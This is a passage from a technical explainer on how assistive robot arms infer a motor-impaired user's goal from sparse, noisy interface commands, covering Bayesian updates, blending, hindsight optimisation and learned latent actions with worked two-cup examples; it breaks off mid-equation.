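# Inferring what a person wants from sparse, low-dimensional control signals, and when to prompt them to reveal it

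## Why a user's commands say so little about the goal

Assistive robots carry out physical tasks for people with severe motor impairments, often caused by a spinal cord injury or a disease such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. A common kind is a robot arm attached to a powered wheelchair, which lets a person who cannot lift a hand open a drawer, scoop up cereal or unscrew a jar. In ordinary use, the person steers every movement of the arm through a control interface, which may be a joystick, a set of head switches, a breathing tube, or a sensor for muscle or brain activity, depending on what movement the person still has.

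Steering this way is slow and tiring, so researchers have added software agents that share the work. To help, an agent needs some estimate of the user's intent, meaning the goal, such as a particular cup or door. People seldom state the goal, so the agent usually has to infer it from their commands through the interface. Gopinath (2022) notes in *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics* that the more severe a person's impairment, the more limited the interfaces they can use. The agent therefore gets the least evidence about the goal from the users who most need its help.

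An agent can use passive inference, working out the goal from whatever commands the user gives, or disambiguation, changing the situation or asking a question so that the next command separates the candidate goals. Both approaches depend on the information in the user's commands.

### Interfaces and control modes

A robot's hand can move in six independent ways, along three axes and around three, and opening and closing the gripper adds a seventh. A healthy arm combines several of these movements without thought, but the common interfaces drive far fewer at once. A two-axis joystick drives two, a head array (switches in a headrest) drives one or two, and a sip-and-puff device (a straw with a pressure sensor) drives one.

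Designers divide the robot's movements into subsets small enough for the interface to control, called control modes. Only one mode is active at a time, so the user has to switch modes to reach the other movements. In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, Gopinath and Argall (2020) had people drive a six-dimensional arm with a joystick, which needed five modes, and a head array, which needed seven. Joystick users pressed buttons to change mode. Head-array users pressed the switch behind the head to step through the modes, and the left and right switches to move the hand in opposite directions along the active dimension.

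A person using a sip-and-puff tube both moves the robot and switches modes by breathing. In the layout Gopinath describes, a soft puff moves the robot in the positive direction of the active mode and a soft sip moves it in the negative direction, while a hard puff selects the next mode and a hard sip the previous one. *Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface* (2020) describes the usual commercial version, which is cruder. The modes scroll past on a screen, and the user breathes out once to enter the highlighted mode, then breathes in or out to move the robot back and forth.

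Many of the commands an agent sees concern the interface rather than the task, because switching modes can take many presses. In a one-way cycle of seven modes, going back to the mode just before the current one takes six. People also switch more than they need to. In *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020), ten people used a sip-and-puff device to steer a simulated robot along paths that required exactly five switches. Without assistance, even successful runs took up to three times that number.

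Much of the problem seems to come from the control device, not just the user's injury. In *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) compared eight people with spinal cord injuries and twelve without, each using a three-axis joystick, a head array and a sip-and-puff device on everyday tasks. How often people issued commands, how smooth the commands were and how often people switched modes all depended strongly on the interface. Injury made little difference to these measures, apart from the frequency of joystick commands. Similarly, in a pilot study with computer games, Gopinath and colleagues gave the joystick and the head array the same control scheme as the sip-and-puff device. People then used all three interfaces in similar ways, and performed worse with the two richer devices than before.

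I would be cautious about the comparison between groups because eight people is a small sample. One of them could not use the joystick and another could not use the head array, so data are missing for the people most affected by their injuries.

### Five defects of the signal

Gopinath describes the input in assistive robotics as low-dimensional, filtered or sparse, and counts signal dropouts as a source of sparsity. It helps to treat dropouts as a separate defect and to add noise as a fifth, because the five mislead an agent in different ways.

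A low-dimensional command covers only a small part of the movement the user wants. Someone using a head array to move the hand diagonally up and to the right has to alternate between moving it right and moving it up, switching modes at each change of direction. While the hand moves right, the command gives no information about how high the user wants it to go.

Sparse commands have long gaps between them. A person issues nothing while resting or while waiting for a scrolling menu to reach the right mode. Gopinath and Argall note that fatigue, impairment and stops for mode switching interrupt the input, so the robot's path becomes jagged and provides less direct evidence of where the user is heading.

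Noise makes the registered command differ from the one the user meant. For example, a breath that is slightly too strong turns a soft sip into a hard one. Muscle and brain signals are noisier still. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes them as noisy and low in bandwidth, and says they vary widely between users and within one user over time.

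In a dropout, the user acts but the interface registers nothing, as when a breath is too weak for the sensor. Gopinath and Argall simulated dropouts by setting randomly chosen commands to zero. A dropout looks the same in the record as a user choosing to do nothing, so an agent that treats the two alike may infer something about the user's goal from a gap the hardware caused.

Finally, engineers deliberately filter raw signals to reduce jitter before they reach the motor, which adds delay. In *Closed-loop Neuroprosthetic Control through Spared Neural Activity Enables Proportional Foot Movements* (2025), a decoder estimates which foot movement a person with a spinal cord injury is attempting. The system then smooths the decoder's output with an exponential decay factor to produce a continuous signal for on-screen feedback and electrical stimulation of the muscles. As an illustration, suppose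 a simple filter of this kind computes each new output as 80% of the previous output plus 20% of the latest reading. If the user has been commanding full left (−1) and switches to full right (+1), the next four outputs are −0.60, −0.28, −0.02 and +0.18, so the signal still points left for three readings after the switch.

### Goal, movement and physical act

"What the user intends" can mean the goal (say, the lower of two cups), the next movement towards it (moving the hand down), or the physical act on the interface that should produce this movement (a soft sip). *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, by Gopinath, Thompson and Argall, connects all three in one probabilistic model. In the model, the goal and the situation influence the movement, the movement determines the act the user has in mind, and the interface registers an act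 that may differ from the intended one.

Things can go wrong at every link:

- Between goal and movement, the user may take an indirect path. Someone who wants the lower cup may first lift the hand to clear an obstacle. Nothing has misfired, but the movement points away from the goal.
- Between movement and act, the user may misremember the controls. A beginner who wants to go down may puff where a sip was needed.
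- Between the intended action and the measured action, the body or the device may slip. Gopinath and colleagues list the reasons why this is likely with a sip-and-puff tube: breath is hard to regulate, users get tired or stressed, saliva collects in the straw, and one kind of input serves both motion and mode switching.

That last reason makes slips more damaging than they sound. If a soft sip registers as a hard one, the mode changes and the hand stays still, rather than going down a little too fast. The next soft sip then moves the hand in a different direction. An agent that sees only the measured actions has to decide whether the user changed their mind, took a detour or sipped too hard by mistake.

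### Two cups

In the example used from here on, one cup is up and to the right of a gripper, and another is down and to the right. At the start, the user is equally likely to want either cup. The interface moves the gripper in one dimension at a time, so it has a horizontal mode (left and right) and a vertical mode (up and down).

| Active mode | User wants the upper cup | User wants the lower cup |
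|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | "right" | "right" |
| Vertical | "up" 90%, "down" 10% | "down" 90%, "up" 10% |

In horizontal mode, both goals require the same command and errors are equally frequent for both cups, so the user's commands don't help distinguish the goals. In vertical mode, the goals require opposite commands, although 10% of commands point away from the cup the user wants. Indirect paths account for 8 of those 10 percentage points, and interface errors account for the other 2. These rates are hypothetical, but the geometry is standard. Gopinath illustrates the same problem with two objects side by side, where motion along only one of two axes helps identify the target.

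Switching into vertical mode doesn't by itself reveal the goal, since the user needs that mode to reach either cup. A user who moves all the way across before adjusting the height can spend most of the trip giving clear, correct commands without helping the agent infer which cup they want.

### Sharing control

People don't want to hand the whole job to the robot. Nejati Javaremi and Argall cite an earlier study in which powered-wheelchair users with spinal cord injuries preferred to keep as much control as possible. A fully autonomous arm would also still need a way to determine which cup to fetch.

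Shared autonomy is the compromise, an arrangement in which the user and an agent both contribute to controlling one machine. They can take turns, or divide the movements between them, or the user can pick the goal and leave the motion to the robot. The form that matters most here is blending, which adds the two parties' commands:

u = α·u_agent + (1 − α)·u_user

Here u is the command that reaches the robot, u_user is the user's command, and u_agent is the command the agent would give to reach the goal it considers most likely. The weight α runs from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the agent has it.

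To set α, the agent needs a belief: a probability for each candidate goal, with the probabilities adding up to 1. In the two-cup example the belief starts at 0.5 and 0.5. Write p for the probability of the leading goal. Gopinath and Argall make α a function of p in three straight pieces:

- α = 0 when p is at or below a lower threshold ρ₁
- α = ρ₃·(p − ρ₁)/(ρ₂ − ρ₁) when p lies between ρ₁ and an upper threshold ρ₂
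- α = ρ₃ when p is above ρ₂

With n candidate goals, ρ₁ is set to 1.2/n, ρ₂ to 1.4/n and the ceiling ρ₃ to 0.7. For two cups, the agent gives no help until the leading cup reaches a probability of 0.6, and it takes its maximum of 70% control once that probability reaches 0.7.

Blending can be very useful when the belief is right. The agent's command covers all the robot's movements at once, so the hand can travel diagonally towards the cup even though the user can only push it along one axis. The user no longer needs to switch modes to get there.

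Now suppose the user wants the lower cup and commands "down", which is −1 on the vertical axis, where "up" is +1. If the agent gives the lower cup a probability of 0.8, its command agrees with the user's and the hand moves down at full speed. If it still gives each cup 0.5, α is 0 and the user gets no help. If it mistakenly gives the upper cup 0.65, α is 0.35 and the vertical command is 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30, so the hand moves down at only 30% of the speed the user commanded. If it gives the upper cup 0.8, the vertical command is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so the hand moves up even though the user commanded "down".

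Farhadi and colleagues describe the experience from the user's side: good inference can make assistance feel like an extension of one's own will, while poor inference produces frustrating conflicts with the machine. The no-help case is less dramatic but probably matters as much. While the user drives right, the belief stays at 0.5 each and the rule withholds all help, even though moving right would serve both goals. (Agents that act on what the candidate goals have in common come up later, as a form of hedging.)

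The thresholds are a judgement call, and the published ones give the agent more control at low confidence than they appear to. Gopinath and Argall's reaching task had five objects, so the lower threshold was 0.24 and the upper one 0.28. An agent with a well-calibrated belief of 28% in the object it considers most likely will be wrong 72% of the time, yet it already holds 70% of the control. In the study with Thompson, Gopinath and colleagues used an even steeper rule, with thresholds of 1.1/n and 1.2/n and a ceiling of 0.8.

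Low thresholds can be justified, because help that waits for near-certainty may come when the hand has almost arrived, and an early mistake does little harm if the next few commands correct it. Even so, when Gopinath and Argall's participants did all their own mode switching, the agent's share of control, α, averaged only 0.25, against the ceiling of 0.7. Lowering the thresholds further would raise α only by having the agent act on weaker evidence, so the other way to raise it is to improve the agent's belief about the user's goal.

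### Measuring uncertainty

To compare beliefs, and later to compare commands, it helps to have a number for how uncertain an agent is. That number is entropy, in bits. For a belief b that gives each goal g the probability b(g), the entropy is

H(b) = −Σ b(g)·log₂ b(g)

where the sum runs over all the goals. Two equally likely cups give 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Four equally likely cups give 2 bits. A belief of 0.8 and 0.2 comes to about 0.72 bits, which may be surprisingly high for a belief that would already put the agent at its maximum share of control. Certainty gives 0.

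Entropy measures how spread out a belief is, regardless of whether it is correct. A belief that assigns 0.99 probability to the wrong cup has very low entropy. The agent's confidence depends on its user model, which is its assumption about how likely each command is under each goal. A bad user model can therefore make the agent confident in the wrong goal.

Mutual information is the expected fall in entropy from seeing the user's next command. It equals the current entropy minus the average entropy afterwards, with each possible command weighted by its probability. A single misleading command can leave the agent less certain than before, but seeing a command never increases entropy on average. Gopinath and colleagues compute mutual information for the measured action, including any slips, at a given robot position and active mode.

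The measure is useful because it depends on the situation. In horizontal mode, the mutual information between the user's next command and the choice of cup is exactly zero, however careful the user is, because both goals produce the same commands equally often. In vertical mode it is above zero, but detours and slips keep it below the one bit needed to identify the cup with certainty.

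## Inferring the goal from the commands alone

An agent that relies on passive inference updates its beliefs each time a command arrives. For every candidate goal, it multiplies its current belief in that goal by the probability that a user with that goal would have issued the command. This shifts probability toward the goals that made the command more likely.

### The Bayesian update

In symbols, the calculation is

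b′(g) ∝ b(g) · P(u | g, s)

Here u is the command, s is the situation (the robot's position and the active mode), b is the belief before the command and b′ is the belief after it. The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The likelihood, P(u | g, s), comes from the user model. The update is recursive, with b′ becoming the b of the next round, so the agent never has to store the commands.

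In the two-cup example, suppose the interface is in vertical mode and the belief is 0.5 for each cup. When the user sends "up", the product is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the upper cup and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the lower cup, which rescale to beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1. A second "up" raises the belief for the upper cup to 0.988. Each "up" multiplies the odds on the upper cup by nine and each "down" divides them by nine, so an "up" followed by a "down" returns the belief to its previous value.

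In horizontal mode, the update multiplies the probabilities of both goals by the same number, so even fifty "right" commands leave the belief at 0.5. Bayes' rule already uses all the information in the command, so a better algorithm wouldn't help. The agent needs either a different command or evidence from another source.

The 0.988 assumes that each command is independent of earlier ones once the goal is known. Detours violate this assumption, since someone lifting the hand over an obstacle sends several "up" commands in a row. In the example, detours account for 8 of the 10 percentage points of misleading commands. If every detour lasts at least two commands, nearly 8% of the users who want the lower cup will begin with two "up"s, where independence predicts 1%. The belief in the upper cup should then be about 0.92. An agent that keeps multiplying by nine favors the cup the evidence supports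 but is too confident, and becomes more so with every further command.

### What the user model assumes about people

Everything now depends on the likelihood. The commonest choice is the noisily rational or Boltzmann model, which assumes that people make an error less often the more it costs them:

P(u | g, s) ∝ exp(−β · Q_g(s, u))

Q_g(s, u) is the cost of issuing u now and then heading for goal g optimally. The parameter β sets how reliable the user is. Commands are random at β = 0 and approach optimal as β grows. If cost is the number of steps left, a wrong vertical command in the two-cup example adds two steps, one wasted and one to undo it, so the 90% and 10% in the example correspond to a β of about 1.1.

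Jain and Argall (2019), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, built such a model for a robot arm. They approximated the cost by comparing the direction of the user's command with the direction in which the robot's own controller would move for each goal. They fitted a single β for all users to pilot data. The approximation is fast, but it can underrate users when the interface drives one axis at a time. If a cup is up and to the right, "right" is the best command available in horizontal mode, but it points 45° away from the cup, so a user who makes no mistakes looks mediocre.

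A simpler model is ε-greedy, in which the user issues the best command with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With two opposite commands and ε = 0.1, this gives the same 90% and 10% as the table. With more commands the two models differ, because ε-greedy gives a slightly wasteful command the same probability as an absurd one.

The ε-greedy model also goes wrong when several commands are equally good. Suppose a third cup stands directly to the right, and the interface has a separate switch for each of four directions. Someone who wants the upper cup can reach it in the same number of steps by starting with "right" or "up", but the model can treat only one of them as best. If that is "up", the model gives "right" a probability of 0.9 when the goal is the third cup and 0.03 when it is the upper cup, so a single press of "right" favours the third cup by 27 to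 1. A Boltzmann model based on step counts splits its probability between the two good first commands, so the same press favours the third cup by at most 2 to 1.

Both models assume that errors are fairly benign. A user who has the controls backwards will be wrong every time, and the agent will assign a high probability to the wrong goal. Interface slips cause a different problem, because a user's chance of breathing out too hard doesn't depend on how serious the resulting mistake would be.

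Another family of models looks at the robot's path instead of individual commands. In memory-based prediction, which Dragan and Srinivasa introduced in 2013, the agent measures how much longer the trip has become than an ideal trip to each goal:

P(g | path) ∝ P(g) · exp(−[c(start→now) + c\*(now→g) − c\*(start→g)])

The function c is the cost of a path, and c\* is the lowest cost of any path. An exact calculation would add up the probabilities of every route the user might still take. That requires too much computation for an arm with many joints, so the method uses Laplace's approximation, which here replaces all those routes with the lowest-cost one.

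If the cups are 10 cm to the right of the gripper, one 10 cm above it and the other 10 cm below, a direct trip to either is 14.1 cm. After the hand has moved 5 cm up, the shortest complete trip is 16.2 cm to the upper cup and 23.0 cm to the lower one. These are about 2 cm and 9 cm longer than the direct trips, which favours the upper cup. If the hand instead moves 5 cm to the right, both trips are 16.2 cm and the belief in each cup remains 0.5.

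How strongly the first path favours the upper cup depends on the units of cost. The belief that the upper cup is the goal is 0.999 with cost in centimetres and 0.52 with cost in metres. The scale of the cost acts as a rationality parameter that someone has to set.

The method also uses less of the past motion than its name suggests. Jain and Argall note that in practice the cost is often just distance. The distance already travelled is then the same for every goal and cancels out, so the only points on the path that affect the inference are the start and the current position.

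A more serious problem arises once the agent starts to help. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, point out that such shortcuts assume the user produced the path. If the agent favours the upper cup, it moves the hand towards that cup, and the new position then counts as evidence for it. Javdani and colleagues avoid this loop by updating on the user's commands alone.

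### Letting the goal change

All of this treats the goal as fixed, which can make the belief very hard to shift. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) analyses the belief update as a system that the user has to control. In logarithms, each command adds to a running total that does not decay. A user who switches goals must therefore put in effort proportional to what they put into the old goal before the agent registers the change.

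Jain and Argall had already built in a way round this. Before each update, their agent moves a small share Δ of each goal's probability to the other goals, to allow for a change of mind:

b′(g) ∝ P(u | g, s) · Σ P(g | g_prev) · b(g_prev)

The sum runs over the goals the user might have had a moment earlier. Δ is set to 0.1, which makes a large difference for the two cups.

| Commands in vertical mode | Belief in the upper cup, goal fixed | Belief in the upper cup, Δ = 0.1 |
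|---|---|---|
| one "up" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| two "up" | 0.988 | 0.976 |
| ten "up" | above 0.999999999 | 0.986 |
| ten "up", one "down" | above 0.99999999 | 0.47 |
| ten "up", two "down" | above 0.9999999 | 0.09 |

With a fixed goal, the user needs ten "down" commands just to return to even odds. With Δ = 0.1, two are enough to reverse the agent's inference, but a single mistaken command also undoes ten correct ones.

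Forgetting also continues while the user sends commands that carry no information. Five "right" commands lower the belief from 0.986 to 0.66. Because Δ applies at every time step, a value that suits an agent updating once per command would erase the belief almost immediately in an agent updating fifty times a second, unless informative commands kept renewing it.

Aronson and Short proposed a similar leak, which multiplies the running total by a number below 1 at each step, but left user testing to later work. Gopinath and Argall replaced the Bayesian update with equations borrowed from models of brain activity. Their method has an adjustable memory span, and when no commands arrive, it gradually returns towards giving every goal equal probability.

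### How well inference works in practice

Jain's dissertation, *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics* (2019), contains the fullest comparison of these methods with assistive interfaces. Its work on intent also appeared in *Probabilistic Human Intent Recognition for Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2019).

Jain first checked how hard the problem is for people. Twelve novices watched a robot arm replay 30 movements that an expert had steered with a joystick. Each scene had two to four possible targets, and the novices named the target as soon as they thought they knew it. The expert switched targets partway through eight of the movements. The novices were right more often than wrong, but they were unsure some of the time and did worse when the target changed. Perfect early prediction is therefore a demanding standard for software that has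 only the commands and the robot's position.

In the main study, 24 people without impairments and six with spinal cord injury, muscular dystrophy or cerebral palsy steered the arm to fetch objects, pour and put things in a rack. Half of each group used a three-axis joystick and half a sip-and-puff device. Four inference methods ran at the same time on the same commands:

- an "amnesic" rule that looks only at how close the hand is to each goal
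- memory-based prediction
- the recursive update with closeness as its only evidence
- the recursive update with closeness and a Boltzmann model of the commands, with β fitted to each person on a training task

Jain counted a prediction as correct only if the right goal led the next most probable one by more than 30 percentage points.

The amnesic rule did worst almost everywhere, and none of the other methods was best overall. Memory-based prediction was best when people kept to one goal, but it failed to recover when they changed goals. After a change, the recursive update with the Boltzmann model was best. It did significantly better than memory-based prediction for unimpaired people on both interfaces and for impaired people using sip-and-puff. It also did better for impaired people using the joystick, but not significantly.

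This is roughly what we would expect from the assumptions. Only the recursive methods in the comparison allowed for a change of goal, which makes them somewhat less certain when the goal stays the same.

The joystick results are more surprising. A three-axis joystick should reveal more than a breath tube that drives one axis, yet memory-based prediction worked less well for impaired joystick users than for unimpaired ones. Jain attributes this to tremor and limited hand movement, which made the richer signal noisier. Only three impaired people used each interface, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason to be cautious about judging an interface by its number of axes.

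The winning method multiplies the evidence from closeness by the evidence from commands. This treats the two as independent given the goal, but they aren't, because commands towards a cup bring the hand close to it. The method therefore probably counts some evidence twice, which inflates its confidence even when it identifies the right goal.

### Helping before the goal is clear

The main weakness of blending is that the agent has to favour one goal before it helps at all, and better inference doesn't remove that requirement. Javdani and colleagues call this pattern predict-then-act and set out to replace it.

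Ideally, the agent would plan over everything it might later learn about the goal. Planning problems with a hidden part, here the goal, go by the name of partially observable Markov decision processes, and solving one exactly is out of reach for an arm that moves continuously. Hindsight optimisation simplifies the problem by assuming that the goal will become known right after the next action. The agent then needs only the average cost of each action over the goals:

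a\* = argmin_a Σ b(g) · Q_g(s, a)

Q_g(s, a) is the cost of the robot doing a now and then pursuing g as well as possible. Averaging Q_g over the possible goals optimistically assumes that the robot will know the goal after this step, so the average is a lower bound on the true expected cost. The assumption also means that the robot never acts in order to learn the goal, which matters when it must choose between helping and asking.

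In the two-cup example, suppose the agent tries to minimise the expected distance left to travel. Moving 1 cm towards the upper cup brings the hand 1 cm closer to it and no closer to the lower one, an average gain of 0.5 cm at even odds. Moving 1 cm right brings the hand 0.71 cm closer to both, so the agent moves right even though it doesn't know which cup the user wants. If it assigns the upper cup a probability of 0.8, the best direction is about 31° above the horizontal, and if it is certain, the best direction is 45°, straight at the cup. When the hand is directly between the cups, moving towards one takes it equally far from the other. At even odds, no movement then reduces the expected distance, and the agent has to wait for the user.

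In their experiments, Javdani and colleagues simplified further by having the agent plan as if the user would stop giving commands. Planning then did not depend on the user model, and the calculation was fast enough to run 50 times a second. The arm executed the user's command plus the assistance.

In the first test, which was an easy one, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, each once with hindsight optimisation and once with blending. Hindsight optimisation was faster (p = 0.006) and needed less joystick input (p = 0.021), but people felt more in control with blending (p = 0.007). They also leaned towards blending when asked which they preferred, averaging 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimisation), though this preference wasn't statistically significant. One participant agreed that hindsight optimisation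 was faster but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

The second test was harder and closer to real use. Participants used a two-axis joystick with three control modes to move a commercial assistive arm, lining up a fork above one of three bites of food. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed data from 22, who each made five attempts with each of four methods.

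| Compared with hindsight optimisation | Success | Time | Mode switches | Joystick input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | lower (p = 0.050) | slower (p < 0.001) | more (p < 0.001) | more (p < 0.001) |
| Steering without help | lower (p = 0.021) | slower (p < 0.001) | more (p < 0.001) | more (p < 0.001) |
| Full autonomy, robot picks the bite | no significant difference | faster (p = 0.001) | no significant difference | less (p < 0.001) |

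Eight of the 22 participants never switched modes while hindsight optimisation was helping. This time people ranked hindsight optimisation above blending (p = 0.006). Blending was no better than steering without help on success, time or mode switches. Its predictor's confidence was below the threshold 69% of the time and took 29 seconds on average to reach it. By then the participant had already turned the fork to point down, which was the hardest part.

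Some of that gap may come from the version of blending used. Its amnesic confidence measure depends on the distance to the nearest target and stays at zero beyond a cut-off, so blending could hardly have helped early on. A blending agent with a recursive belief and low thresholds might have done better. It still could not have helped when the targets were exactly equally likely, so hindsight optimisation would keep its advantage there however blending was tuned.

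In the feeding test, each increase in assistance made people feel less in control. Full autonomy was the fastest method, but on average people ranked it below steering unaided, though the difference was not significant. One person complained that it ignored "the marshmallow I wanted". With hindsight optimisation, a small error in the camera's estimate of a bite's position made the agent keep pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the user tried to correct it.

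Javdani and colleagues also tested the idea with a person and a robot working side by side. Each of 28 participants tied ribbons on four gift boxes while the robot stamped them, and the robot had to pick a box the person wasn't using. People spent less time idle and less time in collision with the robot than they did with one that waited until it was 50% confident and then committed to a box. Total completion times were mixed, since a robot that commits can use a better motion planner.

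Later analysis helps explain why faster help could feel worse. Aronson and Short show that assistance of this kind, acting alone, always moves the robot towards the region between the goals, whatever the user does. With two cups, that region is the line joining them. In the simplified case they solve, the hand settles at the average of the goal positions, weighted by the belief. With a belief of 0.8 in the upper cup, that is 6 cm above the midpoint. The user is then steering an invisible set point rather than the hand, which Aronson and Short compare to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control. Javdani and colleagues' participants could oppose the assistance because the arm added their commands to it, and some of those who preferred blending did so.

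### Changing what a command does

Hindsight optimisation makes better use of an uninformative command, whereas a learned mapping changes the command itself by replacing the fixed control modes with movements that suit the task.

In *Controlling Assistive Robots with Learned Latent Actions*, Losey, Srinivasan and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks on demonstrations, which a caregiver could give by hand-guiding the robot arm. An encoder compresses each full movement of the arm into one or two numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers back into a full movement. The user then supplies the numbers with a joystick, and the decoder moves all the joints. For pouring, one joystick axis might carry the cup level across the table while the other tilts it.

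The decoder needs to know the robot's current position, because pushing the stick down should tilt a full cup but not an empty gripper. Losey and colleagues tested this on simulated five-joint arms. When the arm had to follow a wave using a single control axis, networks that weren't given the position made errors 98% to 100% as large as those of a simple linear method, while networks that were given it made errors 1% to 4% as large. In two studies with a real arm, people using the decoder finished eating and cooking tasks more efficiently than with existing shared-autonomy methods or the usual mode switching.

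The decoder affects inference through the likelihood. Suppose demonstrations of reaching for the two cups teach it a single axis, on which a positive input sweeps the hand diagonally to the upper cup and a negative input sweeps it to the lower one. At the same 10% error rate, the user's first press raises the belief in the corresponding cup to 0.9, whereas under the old mapping the same user might have spent half the trip pressing "right". The update rule is the same, but the new mapping makes the first press more informative. The training data limits what the decoder can do. A decoder trained only on these two reaches may offer no way to push the cups aside and pick up the spoon behind them.

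A joystick with one or two axes still can't express everything at once. In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, Jeon, Losey and Sadigh therefore make the joystick's effect depend on the agent's belief about the goal as well as the robot's position. For example, while the agent is unsure which food the person wants, the joystick chooses between the tofu and another piece. Once the agent is confident that the person wants the tofu, it holds the fork there and the joystick controls how to cut it. The agent weights its assistance towards each goal by that goal's probability, much as hindsight optimisation does.

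Jeon and colleagues prove that, with equal weight on user and agent, the hand gets closer to the true goal g\* whenever

b(g\*) · (distance to g\*) > σ_h + (1 − b(g\*)) · σ_r

where σ_h is the largest movement the user's input can produce and σ_r is the distance to the furthest other goal. At full confidence, the hand is certain to come within σ_h of the goal. At the start of the two-cup example, both cups are equally far away and the belief is 0.5, so the condition fails and the theorem promises nothing. The guarantee arrives only with the confidence.

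A small σ_h gives a tight guarantee, but it leaves a user stuck if the agent has settled on the wrong food. To counter this, Jeon and colleagues add a term to the training objective that rewards the decoder for keeping some input available for moving towards each goal.

That safeguard matters because the agent uses its belief to decode the user's input, then uses the decoded movement as evidence to update the belief. If the agent is wrongly confident about the tofu, it may decode an attempt to leave as a cutting motion. Javdani and colleagues avoided a similar problem by keeping the robot's own movements out of the update.

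### Learning what people usually do

The remaining term in the update is the agent's initial belief. The two-cup example gives each cup a probability of 0.5, and most of these systems also start with equal probabilities. But people have habits, so a record of their past behaviour can favour one goal before any informative command arrives.

Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trajectron V2*, apply this to steering a mobile robot around obstacles. They write the update as

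p(i | u, c) ∝ p(u | i) · p(i | c)

where i is the movement the user intends, u is the noisy command, and c is the context, including obstacles and possible goals. A neural network trained on recorded behaviour supplies p(i | c). It keeps a memory of the path so far and generates several plausible continuations rather than one. The likelihood p(u | i) describes the noise of the interface.

Keeping several continuations matters near an obstacle. If the agent plans to pass on the left while the user steers right, blending the two commands can send the robot straight into the obstacle. Song and colleagues' controller can instead choose the continuation that goes right. A network with memory could also learn that a detour tends to last for several commands, and so avoid becoming overconfident by treating each command as independent evidence.

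Networks trained to imitate recordings are known to copy habits that had nothing to do with success. To counter this, Song and colleagues train the network in simulation, rewarding good outcomes, and add a separate step that rules out collisions. They tested the controller with people using a keyboard and with monkeys steering through neural implants, and report better intent estimates than earlier methods. The implants test noisy signals more realistically than a keyboard alone, but neither group includes people with motor impairments, for whom such controllers are meant and whose habits may be harder to record.

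A strong prior also makes unusual wishes harder to express. If past behaviour gives the upper cup a probability of 0.99, one "down" lowers it only to 0.92 and a second to 0.55. The user has to press "down" a third time before the agent clearly favours the lower cup.

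## Missing, filtered and distorted commands

The update rule starts from a command, and so far we have assumed that every command arrives and means roughly what it seems to mean. Real input has many gaps, and the software between the user and the robot often changes the commands that get through. The agent then has to distinguish what the user did from the effects of the hardware, the filters and its own actions.

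### What a pause can mean

A silent user may be resting, waiting for a mode to come round, or watching the robot do what they want, or they may have changed their mind. The agent can treat silence as one more possible command with its own likelihood, P(silence | g, s). If users fall silent equally often whichever cup they want, that likelihood cancels out and silence gives no evidence about which one it is.

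The belief can move all the same, because the agent's allowance for changes of goal (its goal-transition model) applies at every step. Starting from a belief of 0.9 in the upper cup, silence has these effects:

| Assumption about changes of goal | Belief after ten silent steps | Belief after a very long silence |
|---|---|---|
| Goals never change | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Users abandon either cup with probability 0.05 a step | 0.64 | 0.5 |
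| Users abandon the upper cup at 0.02 a step and the lower at 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

In the last row, the belief ends at 0.75 wherever it started. From even odds, it passes 0.6 on the seventh silent step. The blending rule described earlier starts to give the agent control at 0.6, so the agent would favour the upper cup before the user had done anything.

If the rates are right, 0.75 is the correct probability for the upper cup, since users who keep changing their minds at those rates will want it three quarters of the time. But designers rarely have data on how often people abandon particular cups, and if they guess unequal rates, the system will favor one cup because of that guess.

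The rates also apply at every silent step, as if the person might reconsider each time. Someone pressing a head switch six times to get back to the previous mode still wants the same cup, but at a rate of 0.05 per step, the agent's belief in that cup drops from 0.9 to 0.71 over those six steps. The interface registers the presses, so the agent can tell them apart from inactivity. They may also be evidence about the goal. For example, if a third cup stood directly to the right, switching into vertical mode would count against it.

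Silence is more informative once the robot is moving, because a user who dislikes the motion has a reason to intervene. If the hand is heading for the upper cup, a user who wants that cup might stay silent at each step with probability 0.9, and a user who wants the lower one with probability 0.4. One silent step then raises the estimated probability that the user wants the upper cup from 0.5 to 0.69, and a second raises it to 0.84. If there is also an even chance that the user is resting and would stay silent whichever cup they wanted, the estimate peaks at 0.62 after three silent steps and then drifts back towards 0.5, because a long silence is more likely from a resting user than from one who approves of the motion.

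How much input people give a robot depends on what it shows them. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024), participants chose how much input to give a robot, which displayed its belief about their goal as a percentage in half of the interactions. Both the 25 online and the 10 in-person participants gave less input when they could see this percentage. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes how people who cannot tell that the robot has understood them keep steering even when it could finish the job alone. A user model fitted without a display would therefore be inaccurate for the same person once the display is on.

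### Fading to a uniform belief

Gopinath and Argall argue that a silent user should always leave the agent undecided, unless it has prior knowledge about the task. They appeal to the principle of maximum entropy, which recommends the most spread-out belief that fits what the agent knows. The equation behind their alternative to the Bayesian update, which comes from dynamic field theory, produces this behaviour:

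dp/dt = (1/τ)·[−Pᵀp + 1/n] + λ·σ(ξ)

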